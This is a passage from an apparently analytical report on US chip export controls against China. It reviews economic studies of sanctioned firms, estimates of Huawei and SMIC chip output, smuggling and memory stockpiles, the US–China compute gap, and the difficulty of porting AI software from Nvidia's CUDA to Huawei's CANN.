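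American companies also withdrew further than the law required. They ended relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list 50–75% more often than comparable exporters, and they took on 60–68% fewer new Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the companies feared future controls or that unlisted customers would pass the goods on. Over the next three years, the companies did not find enough new customers at home or in allied countries to replace the ones they had lost.

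The Chinese companies adjusted more easily. After they were listed, they had about as many suppliers as before, but a larger share were Chinese. The revenues of their existing suppliers in other countries also rose. The database records whether two companies do business but not the quality of the goods, so a Chinese supplier of a much slower chip counts the same as the American company it replaced. The data are good evidence that sanctions moved orders to Chinese companies, but they do not measure how much performance the buyers gave up.

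Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked whether exporters in other countries filled the gap. They used monthly trade figures from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the EU and five Asian economies. They made the usual two comparisons, between trade before and after the controls and between China and other destinations, and added a third between controlled and uncontrolled products from the same industry.

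American chip exports to China fell 21–36% after the controls, depending on the method, although the 21% estimate was only weakly significant. American exports of chipmaking equipment did not change significantly. Exports of controlled types of equipment to China from the other economies rose 66.2%, about $11.5 billion above their earlier annual average. The increase was 139% for the EU, 94% for Singapore and 65% for Japan. Exports from Taiwan, whose chip industry works closely with American designers, fell 37.7%.

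The other exporters therefore gained more than the orders American companies had lost. Chinese factories were buying more machines in total, and in December 2023 China's equipment imports were nearly twice as high as a year earlier. Some of this was probably stockpiling before the Dutch and Japanese governments brought in their own controls. Some may have been unrelated to the controls, because the Chinese government was also paying for new factories that needed the same machines. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changing demand within broader groups of products, the increase shrank to about 37% but remained significant.

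Whatever its cause, the surge in purchases complicates both sides' arguments. China ended up with more chipmaking machines even though Washington was trying to limit its capacity. But the machines were foreign, so buying them did not make China self-reliant.

### Where Chinese inventors get their science

Another kind of study looks at the knowledge Chinese inventors use rather than at companies. Chinese patents cite few scientific papers before 2010, and the papers they do cite are disproportionately in Chinese, so Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, linked patents to papers by shared vocabulary instead. They took scientific phrases, such as "layered oxide structure", from the titles and abstracts of Chinese invention patents and searched for them in papers published at least a year before each patent application. This linked 6.4 million patents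 to 38 million papers.

By this measure, Chinese papers supplied 1% of the science that Chinese inventors drew on in 2000 and 26% in 2025. The American share fell from 32% to 17%, and China overtook the United States in 2021. China was ahead in semiconductors and AI, but not in biotechnology, quantum technology or high-performance computing. Chen and Esposito conclude that restricting China's access to American science is losing its effect.

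The measure depends heavily on how much each country publishes, because Chen and Esposito divide the credit for a phrase equally among all earlier papers that contain it. If Chinese scientists publish many papers on neural networks, China's share rises, even if the inventor learned about the subject from an American paper. Chen and Esposito partly address this by checking where each phrase first appeared. In 2025, 41% of phrases more than ten years old came from the United States and 3% from China. Among newer phrases, 46% came from China and 12% from the United States. Most phrases in Chinese patents are old, so Chinese inventors still build largely on foreign ideas, but they increasingly produce the new ones themselves.

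This does not show that controls caused the change, which began around 2000, long before the chip controls. Chen and Esposito also did not compare affected fields with unaffected ones. They use "self-reliance" in a narrower sense that covers the sources of ideas but not of machines and materials. Anyone can read most scientific papers, so they are among the hardest inputs to withhold, but they rarely contain what a foundry engineer knows about running a machine.

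*The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) also found that Chinese patents rely much less on foreign knowledge than they used to, but it concluded that Chinese patenting has become narrower and less innovative over time.

*Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts cross-border patent filings by month from 2015 to 2020 in 39,076 narrow fields. It finds no significant overall effect from the dispute between the two countries, but large losses in a limited number of fields. The losses tended to fall in fields that depended on basic science, fields where the United States was strong, and fields where China was not far behind. The study cannot separate the effects of export controls from those of tariffs and other measures. Companies also file patents abroad to protect their sales there, so a drop in filings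 can reflect a lost market as well as a loss of knowledge.

### Why the results point in different directions

| Study | What Washington controlled | What the authors measured | Result for the Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 59 categories of goods, from 2007 | R&D, and patents including minor ones | Up |
| Cao and colleagues | Named companies, 2013–2019 | Invention patents, weighted by citations | Down |
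| Hayakawa and Yang | Named companies, 2018–2022 | R&D spending | No clear change |
| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | Named companies | Patents, citations and patent value | Up, including suppliers and rivals |

A company that could no longer import a controlled instrument in 2007 could still buy other American goods and work with American inventors, but a company on the Entity List became a legal risk to any American who dealt with it. This difference helps reconcile the two results, since the fall in patents came entirely from Entity List companies with American research partners, while other listed companies held steady or improved.

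The studies also covered different kinds of companies. Those affected by the 2007 rule included many ordinary manufacturers, and the reported effect is how much more likely they became to file any patent at all. Companies on the Entity List were already filing far more patents than other Chinese companies and had more to lose from broken ties abroad.

Patent counts are also a poor measure of invention. Liu and colleagues included utility models, which are Chinese patents for minor inventions, while Cao and colleagues left them out. China IPR's *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data* (2026) warns that patent figures can reflect government incentives and export plans as well as inventions. China had also reformed its patent system in 2006, just before the first rule took effect. Liu and colleagues found that invention patents that examiners later granted also rose after 2007, so the increase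 was not only in weak applications, though a granted patent can still be of little use.

The results also depend on the period. Private companies drove the response to the 2007 rule, while state-owned companies led it in the later study by Liu, Ruan and Zheng. By then Beijing had its national chip fund and Made in China 2025, and was increasing subsidies to the companies that Washington listed. An increase in patents after 2018 may therefore reflect how much the state was willing to spend, which would make it a poor guide to the effect of a similar control on a country whose government has less money.

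The evidence is most consistent on Chinese suppliers. They filed more patents after 2007, their share prices rose after Entity List announcements, and they gained customers among the companies on the list. Cao and colleagues also found that patents rose modestly in fields that supplied knowledge to the sanctioned ones, but that patents by companies not on the list fell slightly in the sanctioned fields and in fields that built on them. A control can therefore hurt the company it targets while helping Chinese companies that might replace that company's American suppliers.

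None of these comparisons can show what the controls did to China as a whole. If Washington's actions since 2018 frightened every Chinese technology company into doing more research, companies on and off the list would have changed together, and the difference between them would be close to zero. Hayakawa and Yang raise this possibility. A supporter of the backfire view can therefore argue that the studies understate the effect. The comparisons would also miss a national slowdown, such as one caused by a general loss of foreign partners.

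### Why none of them measures frontier chip-making

Difference-in-differences needs many companies, and China has very few at the frontier of chipmaking. SMIC is far ahead of other Chinese foundries, so it can't be compared with a similar Chinese company that was not subject to the controls. An average across 182 companies could also fall even if one of them made a breakthrough more important than all the lost patents. The 2007 study covers thousands of importers, but its records end in 2013, before any controls on AI chips.

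The October 2022 controls present another problem because they applied to buyers throughout China, so no group of Chinese chipmakers could still import advanced AI chips freely. The 2007 study worked because officials had considered controlling some goods and then decided not to. Economists would need a similar list of goods to study the 2022 rules in the same way. The research on company patents and budgets also ends too early, covering at most the first few months after October 2022.

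The trade figures run to 2024, but customs categories are broad. Bonnet and colleagues could see that Chinese factories bought more equipment, but not which models, so they could not distinguish machines for 28-nanometre chips from those that could help make 7-nanometre chips. They also could not tell whether factories were using the machines or keeping them in storage.

Patents and research budgets are even less direct measures of chip production. Chipmakers keep much of their manufacturing knowledge secret, and a company can hold thousands of patents and still get poor yields. To find out whether the controls have held back China's best chips, a researcher would need to know how many working chips Chinese factories make at each node, and at what cost.

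## China's chip output since 2022

Until 2020 Huawei relied on TSMC for its best chips. It was one of the foundry's largest customers and, alongside Apple, among the first to use its 5-nanometre process, according to the SemiAnalysis report *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). The foreign direct product rule ended the arrangement that September. Huawei had stocked up on phone processors before the deadline, but as these ran down it turned to chips from the American company Qualcomm that worked only on 4G networks. Its revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021.

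In August 2023 Huawei again released a phone with its own processor, the Kirin 9000S, which SMIC had made without EUV on a 7-nanometre-class process called N+2. TSMC had made the previous Kirin flagship on its 5-nanometre line, so Huawei's switch to a Chinese supplier meant using a less advanced process. In October 2026 the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Huawei had shipped about 100 million Kirin processors since its return, mainly in China.

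### How good the evidence is

SMIC does not publish its output or yield at each node, and Huawei does not publish unit sales of its AI chips. Outsiders therefore estimate these figures from partial evidence.

The firmest evidence comes from teardowns, in which engineers cut a chip open and measure it under an electron microscope. They can usually determine who made it and how. In January 2024 the company TechInsights examined a Huawei laptop processor that had prompted speculation about a 5-nanometre breakthrough at SMIC, and found that TSMC had made it in 2020. But engineers cannot tell from a handful of chips how many others the factory made or discarded.

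Company filings give reliable totals, but these combine old and new technology. Global Times reports that SMIC's capacity reached about 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier. SMIC measures capacity in eight-inch wafers, and each twelve-inch wafer, the size used for advanced chips, counts as 2.25 of those. The highest estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity for 2026, 60,000 twelve-inch wafers a month, would be about 12% of the total.

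Analysts estimate chip output from wafers, memory stacks and yields, and most of those inputs are themselves estimates. Press reports that quote unnamed people are useful for learning a company's plans but less useful for learning what it delivered. Huawei's announcements have been a fair guide to launch dates, but the company discloses little about manufacturing. Tom's Hardware noted that when Huawei announced its own high-bandwidth memory in 2025, it did not say who would make the memory.

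### Making 7-nanometre-class chips with DUV

A DUV machine can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. SMIC's newest process, N+3, needs some lines 32 nanometres apart. Ahmad and Wagner worked out from cross-sections of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor how SMIC probably does this. The machine prints a row of temporary ridges 128 nanometres apart. Other machines coat the ridges with a thin film and etch most of it away, leaving film only on the sides of each ridge. Removing the ridges leaves two thin lines for each one, 64 nanometres apart. Repeating the process with these lines as the ridges halves the spacing to 32 nanometres. Further exposures trim away the parts of lines that the design does not need.

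SMIC's N+3 process packs about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, an older process that uses some EUV. N+3's finest wires are closer together than those in Intel's latest processors, though Ahmad and Wagner call that a cherry-picked measure because most of the other layers are coarser. To match N6, SMIC had to use quadruple patterning on wires for which TSMC needs only double patterning.

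The extra steps lower the yield, and large chips suffer most. If fatal defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of chips that escape them is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the chip. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, gives an example. A phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a 70% yield implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that rate, an AI chip of 800 square millimetres would yield only 12%. By the same formula, a 400-square-millimetre chip would yield 35%, so the same wafer would provide almost three times as much working silicon. The 70% is an assumption, since SMIC's yields are secret, and designers can rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts.

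Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months from starting a wafer to finishing a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar nodes, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The finished chips also use more power. Apple's low-power core is 20% faster than the Kirin 9030's main core at integer calculations and draws 1 watt, while the Kirin core draws 4.5 watts, although part of that difference comes from Huawei's core design.

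### The Ascend line

The table rates Huawei's chips by Epoch's measure, which is peak speed on 8-bit numbers relative to Nvidia's H100 of 2022. The last column gives the speed advantage of Nvidia's best chip at the time. From the 950 onwards, that column compares 4-bit speeds, because newer Nvidia chips are designed to run fast on 4-bit numbers.

| Huawei chip | Volume production | Main maker of the processor dies | Speed (H100 = 1) | Nvidia's lead |
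|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | by 2024 | TSMC, SMIC | about 0.4 | 2.5 times (H200) |
| Ascend 910C | early 2025 | TSMC, SMIC | about 0.8 | 3 times (B200) |
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | SMIC | about 0.5 | 7 times (B300) |
| Ascend 960 | 2027, planned | SMIC | about 1 | 9–18 times (Rubin Ultra) |
| Ascend 970 | late 2028, planned | SMIC | about 2 | not yet known (Feynman) |

On this measure the 950 is slower than its predecessor, the 910C. Huawei shrank the two processor dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch thinks it did so to improve yield, because the 950 depends on SMIC, while many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC. But the 950 supports 8-bit and 4-bit formats that earlier Ascend chips lacked, which makes it more useful for running trained models.

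Tom's Hardware places the 950PR, the first version to ship, between the H100 and the H200. The difference from Epoch's figure may be due to number formats. The 950 performs about 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, close to the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers, but only half as many 8-bit operations. Tom's Hardware adds that nobody can verify Huawei's claimed 2.8-times advantage over the H20, because the H20 does not support 4-bit arithmetic.

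Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips with optical cables, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72. CloudMatrix uses nearly four times as much power as the comparable Nvidia system. A larger Huawei system planned for late 2026 will connect 8,192 chips. Distant chips in that system have to share connections, and Huawei has not published figures showing how much this slows them. Huawei's software, CANN, is also less mature than Nvidia's, so real workloads probably get a smaller share of the advertised speed.

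Huawei planned to release its Ascend 960 chip in the last quarter of 2027, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). It has since moved one version, the 960DT, up to the first quarter of that year and another, the 960PR, to the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips as it targets Nvidia* (2026). A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint compared Huawei's and Nvidia's chip specifications and found that even the chips Huawei plans for 2028 and 2029 are individually slower than the best Nvidia chips on sale in 2026.

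### Counting the chips

Estimates of Ascend output vary widely, partly because some count dies and others count finished chips. The 910C and the 950 each contain two processor dies.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | about 1 million dies | up to 1.6 million dies | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 805,000 chips | under 1 million chips without more foreign memory | Model of dies and memory |
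| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips | Model of memory supply |

According to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, the Bloomberg projections took into account dies that Huawei already had in stock and its internal yield estimates. Some of the projected output would therefore come from existing inventory. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* (2025) reports that about 600,000 finished 910Cs were due in 2026, roughly double the number expected for 2025.

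The SemiAnalysis figure, from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), consists of 653,000 910Cs and about 150,000 simpler chips. Together they contain nearly 1.5 million dies, about 50% more than Bloomberg's sources expected. A widely reported estimate put Huawei's 2025 production at only 200,000 chips, which SemiAnalysis considers far too low.

Epoch's figure of 1.5 million chips matches the number that the Wall Street Journal says Huawei expects to ship. But half of Epoch's figure is a reported production target of 750,000 950PRs, so the two numbers are not fully independent. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. For 1.5 million chips, the 2026 revenue works out to about $8,000 each, well below the $20,000 that Epoch assumes for the better version of the 950. These figures are consistent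 if most of the chips are cheap 950PRs. Otherwise, Huawei is probably shipping fewer than 1.5 million.

Demand exceeds supply by any of these counts. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing scarce components, and DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the chips in Inner Mongolia, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei set to unveil new AI chips as it challenges Nvidia* (2026). Other Chinese designers compete with Huawei for the same factories. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that crowding on SMIC's N+2 lines could prevent Cambricon from tripling its output as planned.

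Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity are just as uncertain. Patel and colleagues expected 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware describes a plan to increase capacity fivefold to 100,000 in two years, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. China's output could also exceed what SMIC's own plants allow. Huawei is building its own factories, and SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Shanghai foundry Hua Hong on the government's instructions, according to Ahmad and Wagner.

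### What the controls blocked and what got through

SMIC still has no EUV machine, and Epoch expects it won't be able to print anything denser than a 5-nanometre-class chip before 2030. Controls on other equipment were looser. Patel and colleagues point out that Chinese companies could still buy ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV machine that can make 7-nanometre-class chips. Chinese factories could stockpile foreign machines partly because Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American rules six months late or not at all.

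Huawei kept some access to TSMC by ordering through intermediaries that hid its identity, until TSMC discovered the deception and stopped production. CSIS estimates that Huawei obtained 2 million Ascend dies this way. Patel and colleagues estimate more than 2.9 million, and conclude that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much smaller without them. Some of the growth attributed to Chinese manufacturing therefore came from dies made in Taiwan.

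Chinese buyers also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Companies had about four weeks to comply with the HBM controls of December 2024. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that time, according to SemiAnalysis, and Chinese buyers accumulated about 13 million in all, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

Patel and colleagues predicted that the HBM shortage would then reduce Ascend output, because CXMT, China's leading memory maker, would make enough HBM in 2026 for only 250,000–300,000 910Cs. A year later, Epoch estimated that Chinese HBM would support about 240,000 chips, but that total output would nearly double. Huawei had designed around the shortage. Epoch thinks the 950PR uses a cheaper and slower type of memory, because in a photograph of the chip the memory appears to be too far from the processor for HBM. The 950PR moves data half as fast as the 910C and is better suited to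 processing prompts than to generating replies. Epoch attributes another 430,000 chips in 2026 to leftover and smuggled foreign HBM, and 80,000 to newly smuggled memory. It expects the old stockpile to run out during the year.

CXMT is improving quickly. Ahmad and Wagner found its memory in some Kirin 9030 phones and Samsung's in others, and judged CXMT's process roughly equal to one that foreign competitors have since replaced. That was ordinary phone memory, though, and stacking memory chips to make HBM is a separate skill. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

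Finished Nvidia chips also reached China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. One adjusts the roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents found in indictments and news investigations for undetected cases, and the other multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The range is wide mostly because the share of smuggling that goes undetected is unknown, with estimates from 20% to 90%. Trade records offer some support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

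SemiAnalysis puts Huawei's 2025 output at just under 600,000 H100-equivalents. The median smuggling estimate is therefore larger than a full year of Ascend production, much of which used TSMC dies and Samsung memory.

### What began earlier and what sped up

Most of the important programmes predate the October 2022 controls, so they cannot be responses to them. Huawei released the first version of CANN in 2018, before the company was put on the Entity List. SMIC was shipping 7-nanometre-class chips by mid-2022, although by then it already lacked EUV machines and had been on the Entity List since December 2020.

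The clearest acceleration is in spending on factories and tools. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, more than all but three companies in the world, according to Patel and colleagues. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports that Chinese toolmakers had 10–15% of their home market before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the government's target of 30%. Their share is 40% in etching and film deposition.

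CSIS argues that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to switch to domestic tools, which decades of industrial policy had failed to do. Chipmakers had preferred foreign tools because they were better, but now they risked being cut off from them. This convincingly explains why buyers switched. But CSIS also says that most of the gains probably came at older nodes, and it acknowledges that comprehensive data do not exist. Beijing was also ordering companies to buy Chinese, and might have pushed harder for that even without the controls. Chinese factories still supplied only about 30% of the chips China used in 2025, against a target of 70%.

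China's most advanced manufacturing has not sped up in the same way. SMIC began making 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, about four years after TSMC's equivalent process. Its first 7-nanometre-class chips also came about four years after TSMC's, and N+3, which matches TSMC's N6, came about five years after it. A team in Shenzhen has reportedly built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers and parts from old ASML machines. A prototype is far from a machine that can run all day in a factory, and Epoch doubts that China will have an EUV machine in production before 2030.

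Without the controls, Huawei would probably still be designing chips for TSMC's best lines. It would have faster AI chips and could buy as much HBM as it could afford, but SMIC would lack its most demanding customer and Chinese toolmakers would have fewer orders. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could have built more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, instead of about 300,000, if it had enough memory for all the dies Chinese factories could make. They favour stricter controls, and their forecast missed Huawei's switch to other memory, so the true loss is probably smaller, though it still seems large. The record suggests that denial reduced the number and quality of China's AI chips but increased the share of the supply chain that is Chinese.

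Huawei's next attempt to make denser chips without EUV machines follows the same pattern. Its LogicFolding technique stacks two layers of circuits to fit more transistors into the same area, and Huawei says this made a 2026 phone chip 54% denser. Export controls do not cover most of the tools for bonding the layers, and Besi, an important Dutch supplier, made 45% of its sales in China in late 2025, up from 27% in the first half of the year. Huawei does not plan to use the technique in its Ascend AI chips until 2030, while Nvidia expects to stack much denser layers in 2028.

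### Growth and the gap in computing power

China's total computing power is growing fast. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting chips and 2.8 million by estimating what Chinese AI companies need. A later count by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, as the Russian site ServerNews reported in October 2026. The count includes Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. American-designed chips would provide about 65% of the 2027 total. Rented capacity abroad would provide 2.8 million, nearly a third, but the count was published before BIS restricted such rentals in November.

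The same study puts American computing power for training AI at about 16 times China's. The ratio for new production is higher. Epoch estimates that Huawei's 2026 chips will provide 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. This comparison includes the chips Nvidia sells outside the United States, but it leaves out those that American firms use from Google and others. The Institute for Progress calculated that if no American chips reached China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China.

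Even the 4% figure depends on the stockpile. The chips with Chinese memory, including the 950PR if CXMT supplies it, total about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Epoch expects Huawei's annual output using only Chinese HBM to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents by 2028, when Nvidia's could be nearly 100 million. Huawei's output would rise from about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 1%, but the absolute gap would grow more than fourfold. Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much HBM from smugglers as from Chinese factories in 2028, which Epoch considers implausible, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

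TrendForce projected that Chinese companies would supply half of China's AI chips in 2026, and Morgan Stanley expects 86% by 2030. But the domestic share rises whenever Nvidia's sales in China stop, even if Chinese factories make no more chips than before. A higher share therefore may not mean that China has more computing power.

Chinese developers have done better than the hardware gap would suggest. The Institute for Progress estimates that their best models are about six and a half months behind American ones, and attributes part of this strong performance to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bloomberg reports that leading developers such as DeepSeek still rely largely on Nvidia chips to train their models but increasingly run the finished models on Chinese chips.

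## How hard it is to leave Nvidia's CUDA

A Chinese developer that obtains Ascend chips still has to make its models run on them. Most AI software depends at some level on CUDA, the programming platform that Nvidia launched in 2007, and CUDA programs normally run only on Nvidia's chips. Huang's case for selling to China assumes that developers who build on CUDA will find it hard to leave. If moving to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, is easy, chip sales would not have kept China dependent for long. If it is hard, a ban that forces Chinese companies to move may end a dependence that would otherwise have lasted.

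### The layers of CUDA

CUDA has several layers of software, each relying on the one beneath it. At the bottom, a driver and a runtime reserve memory on the chip and start programs there. Above them are a version of C++ and a compiler that translates it into the chip's instructions. Programmers use this language to write kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two grids of numbers, on thousands of parallel threads.

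Nvidia writes and distributes libraries of fast kernels for the most common operations. Another library, NCCL, moves data between chips, because a large model does not fit on one. Most researchers never call these libraries directly. They write their models in PyTorch, an open-source Python framework that calls the libraries for them. Companies that run finished models for many users often use vLLM, another open-source program.

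Huawei has built a counterpart to each layer, which *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) and *Ascend to Science* (2026) describe.

| Layer | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and model servers | PyTorch, vLLM | PyTorch with the torch_npu plug-in, vLLM-Ascend, MindSpore |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Tuned libraries | cuBLAS, cuDNN | CANN's operator library |
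| Language and compiler | CUDA C++, nvcc | Ascend C, BiSheng |
| Runtime and driver | CUDA runtime and driver | CANN runtime and driver |

The top layer does little to keep developers on Nvidia's chips, because a PyTorch model is mostly a list of operations that stays the same when the chip changes. The lower layers are harder to replace, because a kernel tuned for one company's chip is usually slow or useless on another's. *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), a paper by Huawei engineers, says that kernel quality matters more to real performance than a chip's peak speed, and that writing kernels by hand is slow and takes scarce expertise.

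Much of that expertise is in CUDA. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, studied vacancies at six leading Chinese AI companies for Epoch AI. In one posting, ByteDance, TikTok's owner, wanted an engineer to speed up its main system for running language models, mostly with CUDA techniques. In another, it gave priority to people who knew Ascend or Cambricon chips.

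### Moving a model from CUDA to CANN

An engineer can often get much of a PyTorch model running on Huawei's Ascend chips by changing the few lines that name the device, because Huawei's torch_npu plug-in matches PyTorch's built-in operations to CANN kernels. Huawei also supplies tools and guides for converting CUDA code. Operations that CANN lacks or runs slowly need work by hand.

Those operations are often what makes a new model distinctive. According to *CANN Bench* (2026), also from Huawei, each new family of models brings new forms of attention, the step in which a model works out which earlier words matter. Many also bring new ways of sending text to specialised sub-networks called experts. Engineers have to rework these kernels for Ascend each time.

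Rewriting CUDA code for Huawei's Ascend chips is difficult because they work differently from Nvidia's. A CUDA programmer writes instructions for one thread, and the chip runs them on many. On an Ascend core, the programmer has to copy data into a small on-chip buffer, compute on it and copy the result out, as *AscendCraft* (2026) explains. *AgenticCANN* (2026) adds that the programmer must cut the data into tiles that fit the buffer, fill one part of the buffer while the chip works on another, and insert barriers that make each stage wait for the one before.

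In a hypothetical example, a kernel adds two lists of 1,048,576 16-bit numbers using a 192-kilobyte buffer. Each list takes up 2 megabytes, so the kernel must process them in tiles. The buffer must hold two tiles for each input and two for the result, so the programmer divides it into six 32-kilobyte parts. Each part holds 16,384 numbers, so the kernel needs 64 tiles to get through the lists. If the programmer forgets a barrier, the kernel may add numbers that have not arrived yet. In CUDA, the programmer can write the addition once and launch a million threads to run it.

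The right number of parallel blocks of work also depends on the chip. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, tested an Ascend 950PR for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Reading from memory took 182 nanoseconds with 56 blocks and 391 with 64, apparently because the chip had only 56 cores of the relevant kind, so the last eight blocks had to wait. Huawei makes several variants of the 950PR with different core counts and memory, so settings that suit one may be wrong for another.

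The engineer may also have to change number formats. Developers store a model's weights in short formats to save memory and time, and chips differ in the formats they support. Blackwell chips can use Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, and NVIDIA (2026) has published a version of DeepSeek's V4-Flash model in it. The Ascend 910C does not support 8-bit floating-point numbers, which cluster near zero as most weights do, so engineers often convert the weights to evenly spaced 8-bit integers. The conversion loses some precision, so they have to test the model again.

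The program must then be debugged, and even a correct program can give different answers on the new chip. A computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers that adds 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 from left to right gets 1. If it adds the last two first, it gets 0, because it rounds −99,999,999 to −100,000,000. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* that moving from CUDA to CANN changes the order of such additions. An engineer who sees a discrepancy therefore has to decide whether it is harmless rounding or a bug, and on a large system the bug could be in any of thousands of chips or the links between them.

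Ríos and colleagues cite a case in which the Chinese model GLM-4.6 scored anywhere from about 0% to 85% on a test of advanced science questions, depending on which company was running it. The companies' set-ups differed in more than hardware, so the range does not measure how much is lost by leaving CUDA. But it does show that checking that a model runs is not enough to judge a port.

### Running a model and training one

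Running a finished model, known as inference, is much easier to move to other chips than training is. The chips only calculate forwards, from a question to an answer. Engineers can port one model, check its answers and then leave it unchanged. If it crashes, some users don't get a reply.

Training adds a backward pass, in which the chips work out how to change each weight, and the chips must exchange results after every step. Small numerical errors can build up over weeks. If each chip fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 10,000 has a failure about every four and a half hours, and the software has to recover each time without losing much work.

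Chinese practice reflects this difference. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training, the long first stage in which a large model learns from huge amounts of text. They found exceptions among small models. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, says it trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Chinese chips, but that model has 16 billion parameters (weights), and Wu and colleagues think the leading laboratories' largest models are probably 10 to 100 times bigger.

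Post-training refines a model after pre-training and needs less computing power. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports the Shenzhen government's claim that a Huawei-led team post-trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. If so, engineers have got the backward pass working for a very large model on Ascend. They have not shown that they can keep many thousands of chips working together for months. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports that Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training.

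### Three ways off CUDA

Huawei has chosen to build a separate platform, CANN. It controls every layer and can design the software and the chip together, but its customers have to do much of the porting. Cambricon and Baidu also have their own software, so a developer that wants to use several Chinese chips may have to port its kernels several times.

Other Chinese designers model their software on CUDA, much as the Soviets built computers to run IBM's programs. Moore Threads' MUSA platform closely follows CUDA's commands and comes with a tool for converting CUDA code. Hygon's platform resembles ROCm, the CUDA-like software of the American company AMD. This makes it easier for developers to bring over existing code, though a kernel tuned for Nvidia's memory and thread counts may still run slowly. The designers also have to keep up with each new version of CUDA, and Nvidia's licence forbids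 users to decompile programs made with its tools in order to run them on other companies' chips.

The remaining approach is to use software that supports many kinds of chip. PyTorch lets chipmakers add back ends that connect its operations to their hardware, and vLLM accepts similar plug-ins. A developer can then keep the same model code while the chipmaker supplies the kernels underneath, but somebody has to maintain those kernels. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes vLLM-Ascend as a separate, fast-changing codebase that replaces substantial parts of the original vLLM and has only some of the features available on Nvidia chips.

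### DeepSeek's V4 on Ascend

DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, is the best-known attempt to adapt a leading Chinese model to Chinese chips. According to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, DeepSeek let Chinese chipmakers work on the model before its release but did not give Nvidia or AMD their usual chance to do the same. Ríos and colleagues report that DeepSeek is said to run V4 for its customers on the Ascend 950.

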